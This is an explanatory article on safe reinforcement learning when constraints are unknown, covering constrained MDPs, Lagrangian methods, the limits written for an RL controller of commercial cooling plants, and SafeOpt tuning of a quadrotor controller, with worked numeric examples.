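# Safety constraints that are unknown when training begins: how they are identified, and why that is hard

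## What a safety constraint is, and the ways it can be unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, to increase the total reward over a run. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognise than to produce, and researchers have applied it to Go, robots and data-centre cooling.

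Many tasks come with things the agent must not do. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive quickly without hitting anyone. A safety constraint is a condition that the agent's behaviour must satisfy, however much reward breaking it would bring. Most methods for training agents under constraints start from a constraint that somebody has already written down in full, but often nobody can do that. An engineer may know that hard braking bothers passengers without knowing how hard is too hard, or may never have thought about the passengers. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with measurements, recordings of experts and human judgements, and nearly all of that work builds on one formal model.

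### Reward, cost and threshold

The model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and most papers credit it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It has the usual parts of a reinforcement learning problem: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It adds a cost function c(s, a), which assigns each state and action an amount of harm or violation, and a threshold d, the largest total cost that is still allowed. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

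maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A cost function can be simple. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box through clutter. By default, the cost is 1 at any time step when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard, and 0 otherwise, so J_C is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. Ray and colleagues supply the cost function but leave the choice of d to the human designer.

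Keeping cost separate from reward means the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty for each accident before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues argue that no formula can convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training has run. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that using constraints in its experiments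 avoided an extensive search over candidate reward functions.

Safety requirements also usually have a point past which reducing harm further is not useful, which a threshold can express but a penalty cannot. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a cost function may also carry over from job to job, since a rule against striking people applies to a robot whatever it is assembling.

They also consider the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, so the constraint only moves the specification problem. This objection seems basically right. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions too, and so concede that separating the cost function from the reward doesn't by itself supply any missing knowledge.

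### Two routes and a multiplier

Suppose a robot makes the same trip every day and can take one of two routes. Route A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and route B has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. The robot's expected cost must not exceed a threshold of d = 2. It can't always take A, but it can earn more than B's reward of 7 by choosing between the routes at random. If it takes A with probability p, its expected reward is 7 + 3p and its expected cost is 1 + 3p. The expected cost stays within the threshold as long as p is at most 1/3, so the best policy takes A one third of the time, for an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 2.

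A learning algorithm can rarely solve for p like this, because it has to estimate rewards and costs from trial runs. The common workaround is the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost, and it is never negative. Training alternates between two moves. It changes the policy so as to raise L at the current λ, and then it changes λ according to how the policy did:

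λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. Cost above the threshold pushes λ up, so that violations weigh more in the next round. Slack lets λ fall.

Routes A and B are equally good when 10 − 4λ = 7 − λ, which gives λ = 1. The best response is always A below that weight and always B above it. Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 0.1, and ties go to A. The robot takes A for six rounds while λ rises by 0.2 a round to 1.2. It then takes B twice as λ falls back to 1.0, then A once, and the pattern A, B, B repeats. Averaged over the repeating rounds, the robot correctly takes A on a third of its trips. But it doesn't follow the one-third policy in any single round, and each round on A is at twice the limit.

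By the same arithmetic, a fixed penalty with any weight other than 1 yields all A or all B, and a weight of exactly 1 makes every mixture equally good, including the unsafe ones. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for this failure of a single combined reward to guarantee each requirement.

Real training oscillates in much the same way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and such a controller reacts late. In one of their runs with a four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step. Their method also lets λ respond to the violation's current size and trend, which damped the oscillation.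 *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the same problem with a more elaborate controller.

The method can still be useful. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the controller at first followed demand closely and broke its temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it moved inside the limits and followed demand when it could. It also violated the limits less than versions with fixed multipliers.

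This assumes that the costs are correct. Suppose instead that the robot learns them from data and estimates them at half their true size, 2 for A and 0.5 for B. Route A still has the higher cost, so the cost model would pass a test that checks only the ordering. But A's learned cost now equals the threshold of 2, so A appears to be allowed. The robot takes A every day, earns 10 and incurs a true cost of 4, twice what the designer allowed. If the learned costs were instead double their true size, the robot would take B every day and give up a point of reward unnecessarily.

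So a constraint needs costs that are in the right order and the right size relative to the threshold. If the robot had also learned the threshold on the shrunken scale, as 1, the error would cancel and the result would again be the one-third policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) addresses a problem where both the cost function and the threshold are unknown. It fixes the threshold at zero, so the learned cost function has to represent both the costs and the threshold.

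They also found the halved-cost failure in practice. One comparison method learned costs with a standard model of human preferences. On a robot navigation task with a cost limit of 20, its policy had a true average cost of 26.97. The policy also earned slightly more reward than one trained on the true costs, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought it was better.

### Limits on the average and hard limits

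The one-third policy meets its limit only on average. Whenever the robot takes A, the cost is 4. If the limit of 2 had to hold on every trip, the robot could take only B, and the reward would drop to 7.

An expected-cost constraint, the kind in the formula above, bounds the average cost over trajectories. A hard constraint allows no exceptions. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven variants in common use. Some bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Some require the total cost to stay below the threshold with probability one, and others apply a limit at every time step, which may change from step to step as a speed limit changes along a road.

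Usage of "hard" varies a little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint hard when its threshold equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can achieve, which earlier work commonly sets to zero, and soft when the threshold is higher. When the threshold is zero, this definition agrees with the one that requires every run to satisfy the constraint, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero therefore means that the probability of a run with positive cost is zero.

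At other thresholds the formulations can differ greatly. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Capping the expected number at 0.01 therefore also caps the probability at 1%, but capping it at 25 puts no limit on the probability.

An average cost can conceal much worse runs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs for several methods on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals. With a standard Lagrangian method, the mean cost was 16.65, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of 51 or more and the worst hundredth about 64 or more. The paper's own method, which aims at safety with probability one, had a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero, and its task score was only slightly lower, at 2.81 against 2.91. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory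 Optimization* (2023), by contrast, tightening the customary Safety Gym threshold from 25 to 0 left the Lagrangian methods unable to reach a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training, so the result probably reflects those methods more than what the tasks allow.

### Four things a designer may not know

Sometimes the cost function is unknown, meaning nobody can say how bad each state or action is. Li and colleagues give the example of uncomfortable driving manoeuvres, which passengers can recognise but would struggle to quantify. Experts can write the constraints, but Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that experts are not always available and may have a limited view of a changing environment, so their constraints can be overly conservative or overlook risks. One alternative is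 constraint inference, which estimates the constraint from data such as expert behaviour, labels or comparisons. Where harm is physical, it can also be measured directly. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, have an agent learn the constraint by gradually expanding a region it has established as safe, before it pursues any reward there.

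When the threshold is unknown, the designer can measure harm but does not know how much of it to accept. Research benchmarks show how arbitrary this number can be. Experimenters have run Safety Gym tasks with thresholds of 25 and 0, and Li and colleagues use 20, 35 and 40 for three navigation tasks in its successor, depending on difficulty. Ding and colleagues give a more practical case, in which several users share a fixed budget and each user's portion must also be decided. *Resilient Constrained Learning* states that, in machine learning generally, one often cannot tell how a requirement will affect performance without solving the whole learning problem.

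Ding and colleagues respond by treating the threshold as adjustable. The designer sets a nominal limit and a penalty for departing from it, and training loosens the limit until the extra reward from loosening it further equals the extra penalty. In the two-route example, the best achievable reward is 6 + d for any d between 1 and 4, so each extra unit of allowed cost raises the reward by one unit (the λ = 1 from before). If loosening the limit by x carries a penalty of x², the marginal penalty is 2x, which equals 1 at x = 0.5. The limit therefore rises from 2 to 2.5, and the reward from 8 to 8.5. The method has convergence guarantees, but someone still has to choose the penalty function. The unknown is now the penalty for loosening the limit, which is perhaps easier to specify when the limit is a budget than when it concerns injury.

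A worse gap opens when a relevant feature was never listed. Safety Gym includes a deliberate example. In the easier constrained version of its goal task, there is one vase, and hitting it incurs no cost. In the harder version there are more vases, and hitting one incurs a cost of 1. The collision has the same physics and does the same damage in both versions, but only the harder one lists vases among the things to penalise. If the list omits vases, better estimates for the features already on it will not help, because a cost function that takes only hazards as input cannot register a broken vase. Ray and colleagues report a standing complaint that handwritten specifications fail to penalise some unsafe behaviours. Many of the omissions are side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that nobody thought to forbid.

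Finally, the constraint may change after training. A policy trained for d = 2 takes route A a third of the time, and if the operator later lowers the limit to 1.5, the robot still incurs an average cost of 2. One answer is to make the constraint an input. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020), the cost function and the threshold both depend on a sentence that accompanies the task, so changing the sentence changes the constraint. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works on agents that adapt without further training, and adjusts the multiplier at deployment, with cost budgets of up to 50 in two navigation tasks and up to 15 elsewhere. On the training tasks, the average multiplier mostly peaked within three episodes, which is quick, but some episodes still pass before the weight on cost settles.

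### Ignorance of the environment

An agent can break a known limit because it is wrong about how its environment behaves. A robot trained to avoid collisions, for example, may still have one if it doesn't account for a wet floor. The expected cost J_C depends on the probabilities of what happens next as well as on the cost function, so an agent that has the right cost function can still misjudge the expected cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, by Sun, He and colleagues, studies policies that satisfy their constraint in training but may violate it in deployment because the real environment behaves differently.

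*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes nearly the reverse of an unknown constraint. A robot crosses a grid in which a janitor wanders at random. The designers know the safety constraint, which caps the probability of meeting the janitor, and they know how the janitor moves. They don't know how much energy the robot uses on each floor surface, but this affects only performance. They can therefore compute a set of safe choices in advance and let the robot explore within it.

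The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A robot will learn about wet floors by driving more, but it will learn that the vase mattered only if an instrument or a person reports the breakage.

### Safety during learning

A method can produce a safe final policy and still cause a lot of harm during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real machine it may matter more than anything else, so Stooke and colleagues state the ideal as J_C ≤ d for every policy the training passes through, not just the last. Lagrangian methods do not guarantee this. As *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains, the objective always encourages a safe solution, but the value of λ at a given step may still produce an unsafe policy. The known convergence proofs also rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so training can pass through many policies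 that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring the damage done during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. If the cost rate times the average episode length is at most d, the average cost per training episode was within the limit. They concede that wild swings can produce the same cost rate as steady behaviour. For example, repeating routes A, B, B gives costs of 4, 1 and 1. The average is 2, which meets the limit, although every third trip costs double the limit.

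Not knowing the constraint makes this harder still. The safe exploration method of Junges and colleagues requires the safety condition to be known beforehand. An agent cannot avoid something nobody has identified, so the missing information has to come from violations, from people's labels or demonstrations, or from careful steps outward from a place already known to be safe.

### Too loose, too tight

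For the two routes, a threshold of 4 or more has no effect, and the robot takes A every day. No policy can satisfy a threshold below 1, but training continues anyway. With d = 0.5, the robot ends up taking B every day, which still exceeds the limit by 0.5, so λ keeps growing by 0.05 a round until reward hardly counts. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a milder version, with an impossible constraint for 7.5 million steps and a feasible one for the last 2.5 million, and found that normalising the multipliers kept learning stable. That helps once somebody has replaced the bad limit, but somebody must first notice that it is bad, and a designer who knows neither the routes nor their costs cannot tell that from d alone.

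Mistakes in a constraint also do more damage than their average size suggests. Suppose a hundred routes all have a reward of 10 and a true cost of 4, and the errors in their learned costs average out to zero. Training selects the routes with the lowest learned costs, which are the ones whose costs the model has underestimated most. A feature missing from the list is the extreme case, because its cost is underestimated as zero. If the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase and the model assigns no cost to breaking it, a policy trained for speed will go through the vase.

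## A building's cooling plant: engineers write the limits

An operator can usually tell from a cooling plant's readings whether something is wrong. It is much harder to list in advance everything that could go wrong, as inequalities that a program can check, and building managers seldom have a reason to try. They had one when DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, put a reinforcement learning agent in control of two commercial cooling plants (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller on the campus and about 13% less at the other site.

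An earlier version of the agent cooled Google's data centres. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that data-centre operators wrote its safety constraints, and that a local control system checked every instruction again against its own list. The new agent needed many more constraints because it controlled more equipment and because commercial buildings' demand for cooling changes with the number of people inside.

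### The plant and its existing controller

A water-cooled plant has two water loops. One loop picks up heat from the building's air. Chillers, large refrigeration machines, move that heat into the other loop, which carries it to cooling towers outside. Operators control the plant through setpoints, target values for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) explains that a simple low-level controller then adjusts the equipment until the sensor reading matches the setpoint.

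Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings. At one site these included a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, the flow of water to the cooling towers, and how many chillers, towers and pumps to run. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. It did not account for the occupants, so an agent that only maximised it would do best by switching everything off. The constraints had to cover everything else anyone wanted from the plant.

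The existing controller, called the Sequence of Operations (SOO), was a set of fairly coarse, hand-written rules for when to turn equipment on and which setpoints to use. For example, the SOO used a fixed target temperature for the water from the cooling towers. The agent often chose colder water, which made the towers work harder but saved more energy at the chillers.

### Limits on actions and limits on measurements

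The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations. Each constraint applies separately at every decision, whereas the standard CMDP has a single limit on expected total cost. The list came from DeepMind's earlier experience and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers, who had never had to state their requirements this way.

An action constraint limits the commands the agent sends to the plant. For example, a chiller setpoint may be at most 42°F. A program can check each command before sending it, and the managers required that the agent never break an action constraint. An observation constraint limits what a sensor reads afterwards. For example, a certain temperature sensor must not read above 45°F at any point in the next few minutes. Nobody can guarantee this because the reading depends partly on the weather, and a small amount of violation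 was acceptable. Luo and colleagues considered penalizing each violation but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone.

Some limits moved with conditions. The paper gives this one:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (o₁ − l₂)(h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a temperature reading, and the other symbols are either further readings or numbers that the facility manager chose and could change over time. If h₁ is below l₁, the limit falls in a straight line from l₁ + 3 to h₁ + 3 as o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂, but it never exceeds h₃. With invented values of l₁ = 48, h₁ = 42, l₂ = 60, h₂ = 80 and h₃ = 50, the limit is 50 when o₁ is 60, 48 when o₁ is 70, and 45 when o₁ is 80 or more. If o₁ were the outdoor temperature, the water would have to be colder on hotter days.

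Other limits depended on the operating mode. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors. Engineers call this free cooling, and it has its own settings and constraints. The agent always produced settings for both modes, and those that didn't apply had no effect.

Some of the hardest constraints covered periods too long for the learned model to predict, so Luo and colleagues handled them outside it. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so one can be turned off only if the rest can cope for two hours. Luo and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules to choose the number of chillers, and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Another constraint required balancing the chillers' running time over several weeks, so they did not let the agent choose the order in which chillers start.

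### How the agent filtered its options

At each decision, the agent generated candidate combinations of settings, most of them close to the current ones, and dropped any that broke an action constraint. This left about 100,000 combinations, compared with around 10 million in a coarse grid without these checks.

Ten neural networks then predicted, for each remaining candidate, the plant's energy use and the highest or lowest reading of every sensor that had a limit. For an upper limit, the agent added the standard deviation of the ten predictions, a measure of how much the networks disagreed, to their average, and discarded the candidate if the sum was above the limit. If the limit is 45°F, a candidate with an average prediction of 44.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes because the sum is 44.7. A candidate with an average of 44.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6 fails because the sum is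 45.2, even though its average is below the limit. Of the candidates that passed, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar allowance for disagreement. On 5% of decisions, it instead tried a promising candidate on which the networks disagreed more, to collect more informative data.

The margin only helps when the networks disagree, and they can all make the same mistake. Early models' predictions often did not depend on the proposed settings at all, because the models were trained on the SOO's records, in which many settings never changed. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so a filter that relies on it keeps all of them or none. Ordinary measures of prediction error did not reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the one they expected from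 engineers' knowledge and historical data. They then cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and trained only on data collected while the agent was in control, although the SOO had produced about ten times as much.

### What "comfortable" has to mean

In this invented example, a manager asks the agent to keep the building comfortable. Only the details credited to Luo and colleagues come from their work.

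Whoever writes a limit must choose which sensor it applies to. Occupants feel the air in their rooms, but the agent controls only the water. A room thermostat measures that air directly, yet a stuck air damper can overheat a room regardless of what the plant does. Luo and colleagues allowed observation constraints only on sensors that the agent's actions could affect. This rule favours the water temperature, which may not reveal that one office is hot.

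Engineers must also choose which water sensor the limit applies to, and the paper describes a real case. A master sensor on the supply water had an upper limit of 45°F. The sensors inside the chillers measured nearly the same water but read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the master sensor read as 43°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which met the limit exactly and saved energy. If the engineers had applied the 45°F limit to the chiller setpoint, the water would have been colder than necessary. Luo and colleagues count the agent's behaviour as an improvement, and it is one if the master sensor is accurate. If the master sensor instead read 2°F low, the same behaviour would supply water at 47°F and still satisfy the written constraint.

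Whether the plant meets a limit also depends on how engineers summarize readings over a period. Suppose three readings, five minutes apart, are 44.8, 45.3 and 44.6°F. Their average is 44.9, which meets a limit of 45, but the highest is 45.3, which doesn't. Luo and colleagues used the highest reading. A manager might reasonably tolerate an extra 0.3°F for five minutes in a shop but be less willing to in the clinic, so engineers also have to specify the tolerance, perhaps with different values for different spaces.

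Finally, limits can conflict. Suppose that on a hot afternoon one chiller cannot hold the water at 45°F, and the second cannot be restarted under the two-hour rule because it switched off an hour ago. The limits don't include an order of priority, so the manager has to decide whether a warm hour is worse than extra wear on the machine.

### When no candidate passed

The agent's filter did not rank the constraints, so a conflict between them could leave it with no candidates. The agent handed control back to the SOO when this happened, or when it exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff at DeepMind or Trane could also switch it off if its recommendations worried them, and someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume. The building management system ran its own safety checks too, and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

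An empty list of candidates could mean that the plant was in trouble, or just that the constraints contradicted each other. Handing control to the SOO made sense in either case, because the building had already run on it for a long time. But nobody had shown that the SOO would satisfy the constraints, and in the trial for which Luo and colleagues report these figures, it broke the written limits about as often as the agent did.

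### Revising the list

During the trials, several constraints turned out to be wrong. When the agent produced no actions, the team found sets of limits that no action could satisfy together, and fixed them with Trane. The team also regularly compared the agent's decisions with the SOO's. Several times, the SOO had taken an action that the agent would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, so the team relaxed those constraints. Some observation limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

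These checks are good at finding limits that are too strict but much worse at finding missing ones. When a limit is missing, the agent keeps running and saving energy, and nothing signals a problem until a person notices one. Luo and colleagues give no example of a missing limit, which is weak evidence that none was missing.

They did find a mistake that could have had the same effect. Some sensors reported in different units from the numbers in the constraints. If an upper limit of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 50°F gives a reading of 10 and passes, so the constraint has no effect even though it is on the list.

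### The results, and what came later

Each trial lasted three months, and the agent and the SOO controlled the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand, excluding the two hours after each changeover. Engineers had tuned the SOO beforehand, so the savings compared with an ordinary plant might be larger. The agent saved least in hot weather under heavy load, when the equipment ran near capacity and the agent had few options. The trials were too short to test which safeguards mattered.

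The claim that occupants stayed as comfortable as before is based on the plant staying within the managers' limits. The results would therefore miss any discomfort that the sensors on the managers' list did not detect.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the two trials as field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. Studies in this field still rarely apply their controllers in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies had done so. The paper also describes a two-month trial in which an agent improved indoor temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

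In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested a learning controller on a home heat pump. It used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). A controller that planned with an engineered model saved 18.1%, so the trial doesn't show which of the two saves more. They estimated that the learning controller needed about a third less engineering effort, but it was difficult to start safely.

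Commercial interest has continued. According to ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites*, Trane now owns BrainBox AI, whose controls cut energy use by nearly 15% at three Amazon grocery warehouses, based on the companies' own figures.

Designers still differ on where to put the limits. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave and Bhattacharjee (2025) use a reward function that prioritizes constraints. They report savings of up to 28% over rule-based control, with minimal violations.

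### Making the limit an input

Managers sometimes change the limits, which should cause little trouble in Luo and colleagues' design because its networks predict a temperature and the limit is used only when the filter checks that prediction. If a manager lowers the limit from 45 to 44°F, the filter can use 44 for the next decision. Many other agents have a single network that outputs an action directly, and they generally need retraining when a limit changes unless the limit is one of the network's inputs.

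For the robot with two routes, a policy that takes the threshold d as input should choose route A with probability (d − 1)/3 for any d between 1 and 4. Lowering d from 2 to 1.5 therefore halves route A's share of trips, from a third to a sixth. Real tasks have no such formula, so the policy has to learn the relationship from a few thresholds.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this in two stages. They first learn estimates of future reward and future cost, and write each as a product:

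Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

The vector ψ describes the state and action, and z depends only on the threshold. If z changes smoothly with d, data from a few thresholds are enough to estimate values at others. In the second stage, the method solves a small optimisation problem for each of many thresholds, including ones without data. The solution includes a weight λ on cost suited to that threshold, and the method shifts probability towards actions with high Q_R − λQ_C. A single network then learns to reproduce the resulting choices for all thresholds.

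Yao and colleagues collected data with simulated robots at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy at 13 thresholds from 10 to 70. On five tasks, it exceeded the threshold by an average of between 0.23 and 3.13. Two standard Lagrangian methods, with the threshold added to their inputs, exceeded it by averages of 2.81 to 23.69. Blending policies trained at neighbouring thresholds gave mixed results. One version exceeded the limit by an average of 48 on a drone task but by only 0.22 on a four-legged robot, where Yao and colleagues' method exceeded it by 3.13. Their method is the most reliable of these overall, but it still exceeds the limit. Their theoretical bound on the excess assumes that the training thresholds are evenly spaced across the range of interest.

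Most later methods give the policy the amount of cost it may still incur. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy uses this amount for the current episode and adapts to unfamiliar tasks without any change to its parameters. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agent kept to most cost budgets on test tasks but exceeded those near zero, which a designer would set when the potential harm is serious.

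In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) train an agent on fixed records, including ship tracks from the Singapore Strait, where it cannot learn by trial and error. For each action, they estimate the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after taking it. An agent with 3 units of budget left may not take an action whose lowest achievable cost is 4. When outcomes are random, subtracting costs from the budget as they occur is no longer enough, so the method tracks a different quantity. The theory leaves out states where every action exceeds the budget, but a real ship or cooling plant would need a fallback for them, like the SOO.

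A limit can also change at each step, as in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. A budget of 10 over 100 steps allows 0.1 per step. If the agent has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.04. In dense traffic, the method also multiplies the limit by a factor of at most 1. If a proposed action would exceed the limit, the method replaces it with a safer one.

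A user can set any target, but the policy may not be able to meet it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that learn only from past records and take a target reward and a target cost as inputs. The paper's bound on how far the results can miss the targets grows with 1/α + 2, where α is the share of records that achieved that combination. If a tenth of the records did, this factor is 12, and if one in a thousand did, it is 1,002. Years of logs from a controller like the SOO, which rarely varied its settings, would therefore be a poor basis for meeting a limit much stricter than anything in the logs.

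*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to any positive threshold because such thresholds "conflate the problem specification with an algorithmic hyperparameter" and permit some unsafe behaviour. This objection is persuasive where any violation is a disaster, but less so for a cooling plant, where slightly warm water for five minutes is acceptable.

All of these methods need a cost function, or records that already contain costs, to give the threshold meaning. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), whose method adjusts its limits as conditions change, states that its safety arguments hold only if the constraints correctly encode what the designers intended. A policy that accepts any threshold can adapt to a new limit on a known cost, but it can't supply a cost that nobody listed. A stricter threshold can even make an unlisted harm worse. Suppose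 route B, which has the lower known cost, passes a vase that the cost function leaves out. Lowering d from 2 to 1.5 raises the share of trips on route B from two thirds to five sixths, so the robot passes the vase more often.

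## A quadrotor: the limit is found by cautious measurement

Engineers who tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, can recognize and measure a bad flight. But they don't know in advance which controller settings will cause one, and trying settings at random could wreck the aircraft. The unknown is a safety function g, which gives each setting a number that engineers can learn only by testing that setting. A setting is safe if g is at least a threshold h, so higher values are better, unlike the costs discussed earlier.

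In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) adapted the SafeOpt algorithm (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) to choose which controller settings to test. They wanted every test to be safe, not just the final setting.

### The task

The aircraft had to move one metre in a straight line and settle there. Overhead cameras tracked it, and the researchers scored five seconds of each flight, penalising position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. The controller set the aircraft's tilt using two numbers called gains. One determined how strongly the controller corrected position errors, and the other how strongly it damped the aircraft's speed.

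Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same score to measure safety. They set the safety threshold relative to the starting controller's score, to rule out gains that performed significantly worse. They expected an unstable controller to score much lower than a stable one over a long enough flight, so a minimum score would probably exclude unstable controllers. The threshold had to be lower than the starting controller's score, because if the two had been equal, the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring gains as safe.

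The algorithm chose from 10,000 combinations of gains, and the researchers deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. It started with one combination they knew was stable, although the quadrotor flew poorly with it.

### From one flight to its neighbours

To predict the safety of settings it has not tested, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that treats the values of an unknown function as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Nearby settings have highly correlated values, and a formula called the kernel specifies how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Given the results so far, the model predicts the value at any other setting as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The algorithm turns these into a lower and an upper confidence bound:

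l = μ − βσ and u = μ + βσ

A larger β makes the bounds more cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2. In their version, a setting counts as safe if its lower bound reaches the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 everywhere. One noiseless test gives 0.8. At a setting whose value has a correlation of 0.96 with the tested one, the mean becomes 0.96 × 0.8 ≈ 0.77 and the standard deviation becomes 0.4 × √(1 − 0.96²) ≈ 0.11. The lower bound is about 0.54, so the algorithm certifies this setting. At a correlation of 0.8, the mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The lower bound is 0.16, so the setting stays off limits even though the mean is more than three times the threshold.

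The algorithm then chooses which certified setting to test next from two groups. Potential maximisers are settings that could turn out to be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. Potential expanders are settings where a good enough result would certify a new setting. The algorithm tests whichever setting in either group has the widest gap between its bounds.

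For example, suppose setting P has bounds of 0.60 and 0.90 and could be the best. Setting Q has bounds of 0.25 and 0.58, so it can't be the best, but it lies at the edge of the certified region, and a reading of 0.58 there would certify a neighbour. Setting R has bounds of 0.21 and 0.59, so it can't be the best either, and everything around it is already certified. The algorithm skips R, even though R has the widest gap between its bounds. It tests Q, whose gap of 0.33 is wider than P's 0.30. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) separates the two aims by first enlarging the safe set and then looking for the best setting inside it.

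In 30 flights, the quadrotor never scored below the threshold. The first three tests were near the starting gains. Later tests spread out as the safe region grew, and the last ones clustered around the best gains, which gave a fast, smooth response. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser uses the same kind of model but has no safe set. It would have begun with the gains it was least certain about, which make the aircraft unstable.

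Thirty flights without a violation are still a small sample. A method that broke the limit in one flight out of 20, on average, would have about a 21% chance of completing 30 flights without breaking it.

### A limit on slope

The original SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast g can change with distance. If g is at least l at one point, then it is at least l − Ld at any point a distance d away. SafeOpt certifies that second point as safe if this lower bound is at least h.

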